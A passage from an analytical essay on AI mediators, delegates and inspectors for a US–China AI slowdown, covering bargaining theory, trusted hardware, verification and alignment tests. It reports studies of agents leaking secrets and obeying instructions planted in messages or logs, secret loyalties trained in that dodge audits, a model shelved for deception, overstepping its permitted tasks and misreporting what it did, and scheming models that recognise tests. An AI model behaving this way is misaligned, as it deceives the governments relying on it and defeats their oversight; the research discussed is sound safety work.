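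The extra value comes from the second player's option to concede completely. This gives the first player 8 and the second 0, so the second would never choose it without an agreement. Under the agreement, the players choose symbolic moves first. If at least one symbolically swerves, the second player concedes and the first gives it 3, 4 or 5 in compensation. If neither does, a lottery leads to the real crash with a chance of 5 in 12, and otherwise to a compromise. In talks about AI, conceding might mean closing a national project and joining the rival's, which a government would do only if it could count on the compensation.

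Players have to treat the new game as they would have treated the original, and this condition is easy to break. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate after a clash. Suppose such programs replaced the 0, 0 outcome in Washington and Beijing's game with 1, 1. If the governments then chose their demands afresh, binding themselves would never be worse than staying flexible, and would be better whenever the other side might stay flexible. Both would always bind themselves and get 1, less than the average of 2 they started with. Each government therefore has to convince the other that it would have made the same demands without the programs.

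Some games also leave little room for improvement. In Washington and Beijing's game, compromise already produces the largest possible total, so any safe improvement through payments must leave each government's payoff from compromise at 3. A rule that proportionally raised the payoffs below 3 would then have to lower the winner's payoff of 4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outside investor. The governments always compromise in reality and use the symbolic game only to decide who pays whom. The investor receives 6 if both symbolically bind themselves, 1 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The investor would expect to receive 2 on average and could pay that much in advance, which would restore each government's average to 3. But after a symbolic clash, each government would have to make a payment as painful as the disaster it had avoided, and it's hard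 to see what would make it pay.

Payments also create a new disagreement over which improvement to adopt, though the parties can still play the original game if they can't agree. Governments can often check whether a promise was kept only after the fact. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements that use such promises, and shows that even deciding whether one of these improvements exists can be computationally hard.

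A related idea, the surrogate goal, changes what a rival threatens without changing the government's own demands. Oesterheld proposed it in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Washington could build an AI delegate that gives in to threats against an empty building as readily as to threats against the power grid. A rival would then have no reason to threaten the grid, and carrying out its threat would destroy only the building. This fails if the rival doubts that the delegate cares about the building.

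Developers might find it easiest to agree before any of this is necessary. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers are in a better position to agree than their future AI systems because they don't yet know which bargaining rule would favour them. They could train their systems to use compatible rules, or build one system together. But companies in a close race may lock in their choices before they see the others' choices.

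### Stronger and weaker states

Suppose one of the two states in Fearon's $100 example were stronger and would win a race 70% of the time. If racing still cost each state $20, it would be worth $50 to the stronger state and $10 to the weaker, so both would prefer any split that gives the stronger state between $50 and $90. A better delegate moves the split towards $90 if it represents the stronger state, or towards $50 if it represents the weaker. Better delegates on either side should also miss fewer deals, so in this example negotiating skill mostly changes the terms of a settlement.

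Binding commitments can change whether the states settle. If the stronger state binds itself to demand $80 and the weaker to demand $30, they race even though both wanted a deal. Commitments also make extortion possible. Suppose the stronger state threatens to do $15 of extra damage to the weaker one, at a cost of $5 to itself. Normally it would have no reason to carry out the threat after a refusal, so the weaker state could ignore it. But if the stronger state could bind itself to carry it out, refusing would be worth −$5 to the weaker state, which would do better to accept a deal that gave it nothing.

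Extortion is therefore most likely when one state is far ahead and can make credible threats. The weaker state would probably give in and accept a settlement, but it would want to escape it as soon as the balance of power shifted. Clashes are more likely between near-equals, because each can hope to commit first. The United States and China are probably closer to the second case, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

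Equal access to good AI wouldn't make the two sides equal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying persuasive models can decide which positions the models will argue for. A government that relied on its rival's companies for a delegate would be exposed to the same control.

A rule against delegates binding themselves would protect the weaker state from extortion. But it would also stop the weaker state from committing to refuse any offer below $30, which would limit the stronger state to $70. A weaker state that expected to commit first might therefore reject the rule, and the stronger state would have little reason to propose it.

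## Engineering studies of confidential mediators and AI inspectors

A government that tells an AI its negotiating limits risks a rival learning them. To reduce that risk, engineers have proposed running the AI inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that runs code on data even the machine's owner can't read. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that nobody can alter the code or data during the run, and that outsiders can get proof of which code is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell chips with TEEs, and the large cloud companies rent them.

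### A mediator in a sealed machine

In the earlier example, Washington would accept a pause of at most 18 months and Beijing needs at least 12. A confidential mediator could work as follows, though the design is only an untested sketch:

1. Engineers from both countries examine the program, including the language model and its instructions, and approve one version.
2. The chip proves that it is running this version, a step called attestation. It computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. It also signs a random number that the governments have just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old proof.
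3. Each government encrypts its true position so that only the approved program can read it.
4. The model looks for terms that both governments would accept.
5. The program returns either "no deal" or "deal" with the terms.
6. It then erases everything else.

Positions that are only numbers can be compared privately without a language model. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that do arithmetic on encrypted numbers to find out whether their price ranges overlap. The check takes about an eighth of a second and reveals only yes or no. But a government's position is more likely to be a sentence, such as "we accept a cap if safety research is exempt and inspections start first". Interpreting it takes a language model, and running one on encrypted data is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private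 Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that one such method takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) with a small model, so a 500-word proposal would take more than two days. Governments could wait that long, but they would probably want a far more capable model, which would be slower.

Duddu and He ran small models inside real trusted execution environments (TEEs), on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. One task was to find the items that several parties' private lists had in common, which resembles a mediator's job. The TEEs did not stop the models' answers from leaking secrets. Hostile questions extracted private items from two of the three models almost every time, and from the third about half the time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. Together, these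 measures cut the extraction rate to between 2% and 4%.

That rate is still too high if a rival can keep asking. If each hostile question independently has a 3% chance of success, 25 questions have a better than 50% chance of extracting something. The real rate may also be higher, because the same kind of model both filtered the answers and judged whether they leaked secrets indirectly, so the judge would tend to miss the same leaks as the filter. But the check took only about nine seconds and a rewrite about thirty, so a treaty negotiation would have time for many more filters.

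### What the answer gives away

Even a perfect TEE can't hide what the parties can infer from the mediator's answer. If the mediator always proposes the midpoint of the two limits, it will propose 15 months, and Beijing, knowing that its own limit is 12, can work out that Washington's is 18. If the answer were "no deal", Beijing would learn that Washington won't accept 12 months. With half a dozen companies, the others wouldn't know which one had blocked the deal, but with two governments it's obvious.

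Repeated attempts would be worse, because Beijing could submit a different minimum each time and halve the range of Washington's possible limits with every answer. Five attempts would be enough to find a limit between 0 and 31 months. The program should therefore accept one submission from each government and choose at random among the terms that both would accept. If the program proposed 14 months, Beijing would learn only that Washington's limit is at least 14. Each government would still have a reason to misstate its limit, as bargaining theory predicts.

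*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using TEEs to address an older problem in commerce. An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterward. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a TEE, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the program releases the idea and the payment together. If either leaves, the program deletes everything.

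They prove that the inventor should reveal everything, as long as the idea isn't worth more than the hardware can protect. To calculate that value, they suppose that the secret is split among machines from different providers, and that *k* of these providers would have to collude to steal it. If each has a probability *p* of exposing the theft and would pay a penalty *C*, a secret of value ω is safe when

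$$\omega \le kC\,\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k}.$$

With *p* at one half and a penalty *C* of $100 million, one provider can protect a secret worth up to $100 million, and three can protect one worth up to $2.1 billion. This works for companies that fear penalties, but a government could order its own chipmaker to steal a rival's secret and then shield the chipmaker from punishment, which would make *C* close to zero.

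The model also allows for agents that make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues show that a cap on what the buyer's agent may spend lets the buyer profit despite larger errors. A government could similarly cap what its delegate may concede.

*NDAI Agreements* is theoretical, but Bottazzi and Park (2026) tried to put it into practice in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. They first built a prototype matchmaking app that kept people's profiles private unless they were compatible, but gave up on it as a test because the profiles varied too much to score consistently. They then let language models playing Diplomacy negotiate in private, promising that nobody would learn what they had said if they didn't reach a pact. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances than they did with ordinary negotiation.

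Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models couldn't judge when to treat a room as secure. They had ten models act as an inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent saw | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it was not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was in a TEE | 0.45 |
| The same statement and an attestation that passed | 0.47 |
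| The same statement and an attestation that failed | 0.09 |

The models reacted very differently to an attestation that passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed about 70% less. A delegate that responds like GPT-4o could miss a good deal by withholding information in a secure environment. A government should worry more that an unsupported statement raised disclosure by almost half, since a rival could easily make one. The models weren't in a trusted execution environment and the attestations were fake, so withholding information was the right response, but the models had no way to detect this.

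### An inspector that answers yes or no

An AI inspector could use the same hardware. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical regulator who wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data safely, when the business doesn't want to reveal its systems. The two agree on a model and a question, and fix both in a program that can output only "YES" or "NO". The program gives the model access to the company's code and data, and notifies both sides if the model finds a violation. For a slowdown, the question could be whether any training run exceeded the cap.

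The restricted output protects the inspected country even if the model is dishonest, provided that nothing else leaves the machine. One yes-or-no answer a day can carry at most 365 bits a year, so smuggling out a 100-gigabyte AI model would take about two billion years. The country that receives the answers still has to trust the model to be honest, which is a question of alignment.

An AI inspector that can answer only "YES" or "NO" to whether it found a violation would have to answer "NO" about a company that had withheld the incriminating records. Forethought's version of the inspector also reports whether it had good access to the data and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. A longer report can leak more secrets, so allowing a third answer, "not enough access", would be a reasonable compromise.

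A true answer can reveal a secret. Stephenson and colleagues note that during the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. If an inspector certified that an American model was very capable although its training had stayed under the cap, the Chinese government would learn that American researchers had found a more efficient method.

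Choosing the model is also difficult. Both sides generally need to be able to examine the model to verify which one is running, but a government with its own copy could privately test falsified records on it until it found some that the model accepted. The governments could make this harder by approving a dozen models and picking one at random on the day of the inspection.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether a model was competent enough for such work. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check whether solutions to a colouring puzzle were correct. It was right only 35% of the time and approved only 14% of the correct solutions, so as an inspector it would have wrongly accused most compliant parties. Newer models would do much better, and even Gemini 1.5 Flash did better when it wrote a program to check the solutions. An ordinary program might also be the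 best way to check compliance with a compute cap, leaving the AI to interpret ambiguous records.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation.

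It's hard to show that a warhead is genuine without revealing how it works. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method based on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing anything else.

An inspector sends neutrons through a warhead into detectors behind it. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another, the owner secretly preloads the detectors with counts of 700 and 300, so both end at 1,000. The inspector sees the same number on both and learns nothing about the design. If a fake let 400 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector would read 1,100.

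The owner could cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on one known to be genuine. A rigged set has an even chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where it would give the wrong reading. After ten rounds, the chance of catching the owner is 99.9%.

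*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated zero-knowledge comparison on test objects, using detectors without electronics. The system never acquires secret data about the objects, so it has none to leak. An AI inspector has to read secret information and keep it confidential, which is harder to guarantee. It also has no equivalent of a genuine warhead against which to compare a training run.

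Warhead inspection methods have limits too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that they often need special hardware and rely on one-time measurements. An international partnership has spent more than a decade developing inspection tools and procedures and has tested them in mock exercises.

### What is ready now

Two long studies assess how governments could verify an AI agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon each verification method could be ready.

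| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Immediately, if governments allow access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies | Any kind of breach | Now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | The chips can't join a large training run | Probably soon, with small changes to existing technology |
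| A secure processor beside each AI chip | The chip is doing the declared work | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Power sensors and devices that read traffic between chips | No unexplained work is going on | After more research |
| Repeating samples of declared work | The work happened as declared | After both sides have a data centre they trust |
| An AI evaluator that both sides trust | Complex properties, such as whether a model is dangerous | Depends on progress in AI |

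AI does the checking only in the last row, although it could help analyse the evidence in the others. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they examined to need years of research, but think that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Human inspectors could therefore start soon if governments let them in. AI inspectors would matter most to a government that wanted a slowdown but, like Khrushchev, feared that foreign inspectors would be spies.

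Several of these methods contribute to compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the chip time that the declared work needed and check that too little is left over for a violation. This is demanding under the draft treaty because 16 H100 chips would reach the banned level in two years, using about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them. Over a year, they would have to account for 99.7%, because a banned run would need only 32 of the 10,000 chips.

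Baker and colleagues focus on larger violations, involving thousands of chips for several months. By the treaty's figures, running 2,000 H100s for three months would reach about fifteen times its ceiling. Governments that rely on these methods might therefore have to accept a higher ceiling than the treaty's.

Researchers have started to work on individual parts of these systems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks what work an Nvidia H200 is doing by measuring the electric current it draws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. It does not settle whether the declared work is allowed, which an AI inspector would be well suited to check.

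### How a government could defeat the system

A TEE is weakest against attackers with physical access to the machine. In 2025 academic researchers reported that such attackers could use cheap equipment to extract secrets from several leading secure chips. A government has that kind of access to every data centre on its territory. Duddu and He do not test such attacks, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. A mediator might need only one machine, which guards from both countries could watch, but an AI inspector would need protected machines in many data centres for years.

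The parties also have to trust whoever made the chip. Attestation in Duddu and He's system depends on keys from Intel and Nvidia, and the Chinese government would have to believe that the US government hadn't obtained them. The two governments could run the mediator on an American chip and a Chinese one and compare the answers. This would help detect a rigged answer, but it would put each government's secrets in two machines, either of which might leak them.

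A government could also feed the inspector false records. Duddu and He's system takes a fingerprint of every file the model reads. This proves that nobody changed the file afterwards, but not that it was true to begin with. The inspector would have to compare the records with something harder to fake, such as power use or a repeat of the declared work. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such repeats as an unsolved problem.

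An AI inspector cannot check a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can spread a training run over many small sites. This works better for new chips than for chips that governments have already lost track of.

The experiments so far can show whether a component works, how fast it runs, or how often it leaks under a known attack. They provide much less evidence about how well it would resist an intelligence agency with months to prepare. Duddu and He protected details in Wikipedia passages, and Bottazzi and Park used made-up negotiations. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they discuss still have to be built or stress-tested.

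*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export controls on AI chips could provide some practice with such systems. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Engineers would learn a lot from running such a system. But Beijing would first encounter it as a way for Washington to keep chips out of China, which could make it harder for Beijing to trust the technology later, when it might have to.

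## How well aligned the AI must be, and what tests of current models show

A secure chip can prove which AI model it is running, but not that the model is honest or treats both sides fairly. How much this matters depends on the model's job and how much of its work people can check.

### What people could check

| Role | What people could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Wrong facts and weak arguments in a memo | A slight tilt across many memos, or an option that it never mentions |
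| Drafter | Bad clauses, since both sides read the whole text | A loophole that neither side's lawyers notice |
| Delegate | A bad deal, if its government has to approve it | Secrets it has already given away, and better deals it never proposed |
| Mediator | Terms that are worse than no deal | A lean towards one side among the terms that both would accept |
| Inspector | A false accusation, which the accused can rebut | A breach that it doesn't report |
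| Enforcer | A wrong penalty, but only after applying it | A penalty that it will fail to apply when the time comes |

Drafting an agreement requires little trust in the AI, because both sides see everything it produces. If a draft capped the size of each training run without saying whether four merged runs count as one, lawyers from either country could find the gap, and each country could have its own AI look for other gaps.

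Governments cannot see how a mediator weighs their positions. Suppose again that Washington would accept a pause of up to 18 months and Beijing needs at least 12. A fair mediator that picks at random from the whole numbers in that range would propose 13 months or less two times in seven, so neither government could tell from a proposal of 13 whether the mediator was biased towards Washington. Engineers could look for bias beforehand by running the mediator on invented positions. If bias lowered its average proposal from 15 months to 14, a hundred trials would normally be enough to detect it, provided that the mediator behaves the same way in trials as in real talks.

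A government that has kept to the cap knows when the inspector accuses it falsely, but if the inspector misses or conceals a breach, only those who committed it know. An inspector's mistakes are also much more harmful than a mediator's. Beijing might lose two months of a pause to a biased mediator, but it can always refuse terms that are worse than no deal. If an inspector does not report a secret sprint, Beijing could lose everything it signed the treaty to protect.

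### The properties needed

Between them, these jobs call for seven properties:

- Honesty: the AI doesn't mislead any party, including about what it has done itself.
- Confidentiality: it passes on only what a party has allowed it to.
- Even-handedness: it applies the same standards to every party.
- Resistance to manipulation: flattery, pressure or instructions planted in a document don't change its conclusions.
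- No hidden loyalty, whether to its maker or to a government.
- Staying within its mandate: it does only what it has permission to do, and asks when unsure.
- No stake in the outcome, including in whether AI development slows.

An AI delegate should favour its own government, so it doesn't need to be impartial, but an AI mediator does. Bargaining theory suggests that parties can sometimes believe an openly biased mediator, so hidden bias is more dangerous than open bias.

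### Secrets, mandates and tricks

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) as agents for ordinary people in 1,435 simulated negotiations over refunds, hospital bills, rent and similar matters. Each agent had a limit it must never cross, a range in which it had to ask its client before accepting, and private facts it was not supposed to reveal. In the slowdown talks, the equivalent would be a delegate from Washington that may accept a pause of up to 12 months, must ask about anything between 12 and 18, and must refuse anything longer. In 30% of the situations, the client tightened the limit partway through. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal existed and the agent should have walked away.

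Liu counted a negotiation as a success only if the agent reached the right outcome without breaking its client's trust. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, while a simple rule-following program that Liu wrote for comparison managed 92%. Of all the deals the models made, 48% breached at least one duty to the client. Depending on the model, agents:

- revealed the client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations
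- accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the necessary permission in 2% to 23%
- obeyed an instruction that the other side had slipped into a message in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained one

In this simulation, the other side always exploits any secret it learns. When the rule-following program added one sentence stating its client's limit, its share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero. Liu made the other side harsher than today's AI bargainers, which often fail to use such information, but a foreign ministry would use it.

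The tests left out the strongest commercial models and ran the others with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the best available delegates would probably do better. Larger models in the same family tended to be more faithful, but none of these trends was statistically significant, so scale alone may not be enough. Liu tried extra instructions and a guard written in ordinary code on only one model, and neither helped much.

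Stronger models also leak secrets. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested two leading models of that year, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in negotiations among several agents. Telling the models explicitly which facts were secret reduced the share of those facts they leaked by only 4.1 and 5.4 percentage points.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that is otherwise doing its job properly can leak a secret by supporting a legitimate request with a fact that nobody asked for. A delegate might ask for the treaty's first review in month nine and add that its country's new data centre opens in month ten. In one of the paper's examples, the same model leaked nothing when it ran the same scenario with a different random seed, so a delegate that keeps a secret in one rehearsal may give it away in the next.

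Governments could reduce these leaks by allowing their delegates to exchange only numbers and standard clauses. This would remove most opportunities to volunteer a fact, but also much of what makes a language model more useful than the bargaining programs of the 1980s. A series of offers can still reveal a government's negotiating limit.

Planted instructions are a bigger problem for an inspector than for a delegate, because almost everything an inspector reads comes from the government it is checking. That government could put an instruction to report "no violation" in thousands of log files and would need only one to work.

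### Honesty and persistence

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some internal tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

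Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. One improvement was that it gave up on tasks less often. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it persist through obstacles. These press accounts rely on OpenAI's own testing and give no failure rates, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults.

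An AI inspector working under a treaty should stop at obstacles that most customers would want an agent to get past. If it finds a locked directory, it should report that it didn't have enough access. If it breaks in to finish the inspection, it has done what Khrushchev feared from foreign inspectors. Governments that adapt a commercial model for this work would have to undo some of the training that made it successful.

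Astra's regression also gives engineers from both countries a reason to examine each new model before using it in an AI mediator. They might reasonably decide to keep an older one.

### Fairness between countries

Researchers use two definitions of national bias in AI models. Under the first, a model is unbiased if it accurately represents what each country does. Under the second, it is unbiased if it judges the same act the same way whichever country commits it. An AI working as a government's analyst mainly needs to be unbiased in the first sense, while one working as a mediator or inspector needs to be unbiased in both.

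*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used the first definition and 722 records from the UN Security Council. Across five tests, four fairly small models leaned against China and Russia and towards the United States, Britain and France. In one test, the models had to vote as each permanent member on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. They gained a point for predicting a vote in favour from a country that had voted against, gained half a point for smaller errors in that direction, and lost points for errors in the opposite direction. For the United States, the models scored between 16 and 24.5, so all four expected much more American support than there was. An AI analyst with this bias would tell Beijing that Washington is easier to satisfy than it is, and consulting another of these models wouldn't correct the error.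 For China, GPT-4o-mini scored −30 and the others scored between 4 and 9, so comparing models would at least have revealed a disagreement.

Some of the other results may not be bias. When Choi and colleagues told the models that a resolution had failed because of a veto and asked who had probably cast it, Mistral's model named Russia almost 90% of the time. All of these resolutions had passed, so Choi and colleagues count any concentration on one country as bias. But Russia is a sensible guess, because it vetoes resolutions far more often than Britain or France, which last did so in 1989. The models also ranked China as less cooperative than its votes implied on six of the Council's eight functions. A country can vote for a resolution and then ignore it, so the models may have drawn on information that a voting record leaves out.

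Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues used the second definition in *Poli-Bias* (2026). They wrote 61 descriptions of possible breaches of international law, from war crimes to violations at sea, and gave each one to seven open-weight models twice, swapping the two countries' roles the second time. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. Another AI model then scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly it treated the two countries.

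Average scores for countries in conflict or political tension ranged from 2.9 to 5.0. Rewording just the first sentence of a prompt changed the answers noticeably, so the better measure is the gap between these scores and those for a control group of fictional or uncontested countries. All seven models were less even-handed about the countries in conflict or tension, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. A second AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order, and hiding the countries' names from the judges made little difference.

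The worst cases came from refusals. Two Chinese models from the Qwen3.5 family rejected a story's premise for one country but not the other in 22% and 14% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, while no other model did so in more than 3%. Both Qwen models were also much less even-handed when China was one of the countries, although another Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.7, showed no such pattern. An AI inspector with this fault could accept evidence of a breach by one country and dismiss identical evidence against the other. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest unevenness score, partly because it often refused to discuss either version, which would not help a mediator.

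The same model can also give different countries different advice. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The models tested are now old, but if the pattern persists, two governments that consult the same model in a crisis could be advised to escalate to different degrees.

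Flattery is the manipulation most likely to affect an AI analyst, and there is little evidence on it. Abboud and colleagues tested whether models change their legal analysis when a user mentions being from one of the two countries. The answers often changed, but the overall tilt towards the user's country was small and statistically significant for only one of the seven models. This is mildly encouraging, but an official who works with an analyst for months reveals far more than their nationality. An analyst that has learned which conclusions please a minister could cause harm that this test wouldn't detect. According to Forethought, making a delegate serve its principal's real interests instead of seeking immediate approval is an unsolved problem.

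### Loyalties that a developer hides

A government might agree to use a rival's model if its own engineers could rule out a hidden loyalty. To test whether auditors could find one, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model to favour a particular politician in certain circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time in those circumstances and in at most 2.5% of conversations otherwise.

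Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models. None exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what would trigger it. An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell the altered models from normal ones either. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best of the five methods succeeded in 17% of attempts, and most of the others in far fewer.

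In diplomacy, auditors would know which loyalty to look for. Chinese engineers examining an American model, for example, would look for loyalty to Washington. The results suggest that knowing this would help them, but not enough. The tests used small models with a crude loyalty, and an intelligence agency could probably hide a subtler one.

Reading the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated samples of the data could pick out planted examples even when they made up only one in 32, though less precisely than when they were more common. Two governments that want a mediator they both trust might therefore have to train it together, or at least let both sides search all its training data. AI companies guard their training data closely, so a jointly trained mediator would probably be weaker than the best commercial models.

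### A stake in the slowdown

An AI mediator in these talks would be helping to decide the future of AI, so it or its developer might prefer a particular result. Goldhaber points out that AI companies have a strong incentive to make their advisers play down the risk of catastrophe. A model could also acquire a preference in training, for example if most of that training rewarded it for making AI systems more capable.

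None of the tests above measures this. Researchers could measure it by giving an AI mediator the same two sets of confidential positions twice, labelled once as talks about AI training and once as talks about missiles. If it consistently proposed shorter pauses or reported more obstacles in the AI version, it would have a stake in the outcome or a bias with the same effect. The comparison would catch a preference the model wasn't hiding, but a model that was hiding one might recognise the test.

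### Whether the hard part would already be done

If developers could build an AI that stays honest when nobody can check it, keeps secrets under pressure and has no hidden aims, they would seem to have solved most of the alignment problem. But the main purpose of a slowdown is to buy time to solve that problem. AI might therefore be too untrustworthy to broker a slowdown agreement until the world no longer needs one.

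One reply is that developers could align some AI systems well enough to trust before they can align more capable ones. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Redwood Research, is the most detailed discussion of when people could safely hand important decisions to AI systems. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be misaligned, recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Weaker systems are less likely to pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals (known as scheming). They are also easier to oversee and would find it harder to seize power. An AI about as capable as a very good diplomat might therefore be trustworthy at a time when nobody knows how to align anything much smarter, and the slowdown would give researchers time to learn how.

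This reply is reasonable, but it depends on AI systems gaining the necessary skills before the dangerous ones. Redwood Research worries that AI systems might need to learn as efficiently as top human experts before people could rely on them. Such systems could quickly become far better than humans by training on much more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Redwood guesses that this level of learning won't be necessary, but it isn't confident.

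A second reply is that brokering an agreement needs much less trust than running the whole transition to advanced AI. In what Redwood Research calls full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions, and people could no longer contain them if they were hostile. This might involve hundreds of thousands of copies working for months at fifty times human speed. A mediator could be one program that runs for an afternoon and returns terms that both governments read before signing. Redwood also describes partial deference, in which people trust AI systems with some tasks and keep safeguards or human judgement for the rest.

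How well this second reply works depends on the AI's role. Analysts and drafters hardly need alignment to be solved, because officials can check their work and ignore it. A mediator that secretly opposed a slowdown could falsely report that no deal exists. That would waste an opportunity and might persuade the governments to stop looking, but it wouldn't bind either of them to a bad treaty. An inspector needs more trust, though power meters and human visits could catch some of its lies. The circularity objection is strongest against an inspector that has to judge whether a rival's next system is safe to build, as Carlsmith's version of a lasting slowdown requires. The inspector would need to know how to recognise an aligned system, which is what the slowdown is supposed to give researchers time to learn.

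Redwood Research also suggests that developers might not need to solve the whole alignment problem at the start, if each generation of AI systems gains enough time to align the next. It hopes that sufficiently aligned, wise and competent systems would work on making their successors more so. They could gain time for this work, for example by coordinating with foreign rivals or advocating policy. Redwood guesses that, after a good start, such systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over other projects.

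The estimate assumes that the first systems aren't schemers, and Redwood says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the problem. Beijing would notice that Redwood mentions both sabotaging foreign adversaries and coordinating with them as ways to gain time.

The circularity objection also leaves out whom the AI is aligned with. Redwood Research wants these systems to accept correction from a particular group of people or a structure that people run, such as part of the US government. A system that did this perfectly would make an excellent delegate for the US, but China would be foolish to accept it as a mediator. Solving alignment in the usual sense therefore wouldn't produce a neutral AI, let alone a way to prove its neutrality to a rival. Forethought thinks AI arbitration needs a level of verifiable fairness that isn't attainable today.

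### Skill in the wrong hands

Wei Dai warns that strategic skill would help misaligned near-human systems take over, and this applies to AI delegates and mediators too. One commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* worried more about systems slightly beyond human level, because one that was a good strategist and only moderately misaligned might work out how to make its successors serve its own goals.

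Delegates and mediators need strategic skill to work out what each side would accept, but an inspector that compares training logs with power readings needs very little. Governments could therefore use a less capable model as the inspector, the role that requires more trust, and such a model would also be easier to examine. The same commenter expects strategic skill to improve with the general direction of AI development whether or not anyone aims for it, so governments may not be able to keep it out of the strongest models.

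Governments would still have to rely heavily on tests, and Redwood Research warns that behavioural tests can be very misleading if a model is scheming or if somebody has tampered with its training data. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a particular problem for an AI inspector. Forethought suggests building a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit. An inspector would need that skill to recognise falsified records, but it would also help the inspector recognise a test. The two governments could make tests harder to recognise by inserting a few invented breaches into genuine inspections, so that the inspector never knew which cases were real. They would have to agree in advance on who writes the fake breaches and how to prove afterwards that they were fake.

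## Whether to speed up coordination tools ahead of other AI uses

If two governments want an AI inspector, they will need one that somebody has already built and tested. People who want to prepare for this have to decide whether to work on such tools now, ahead of other uses of AI.

### Changing the order of inventions

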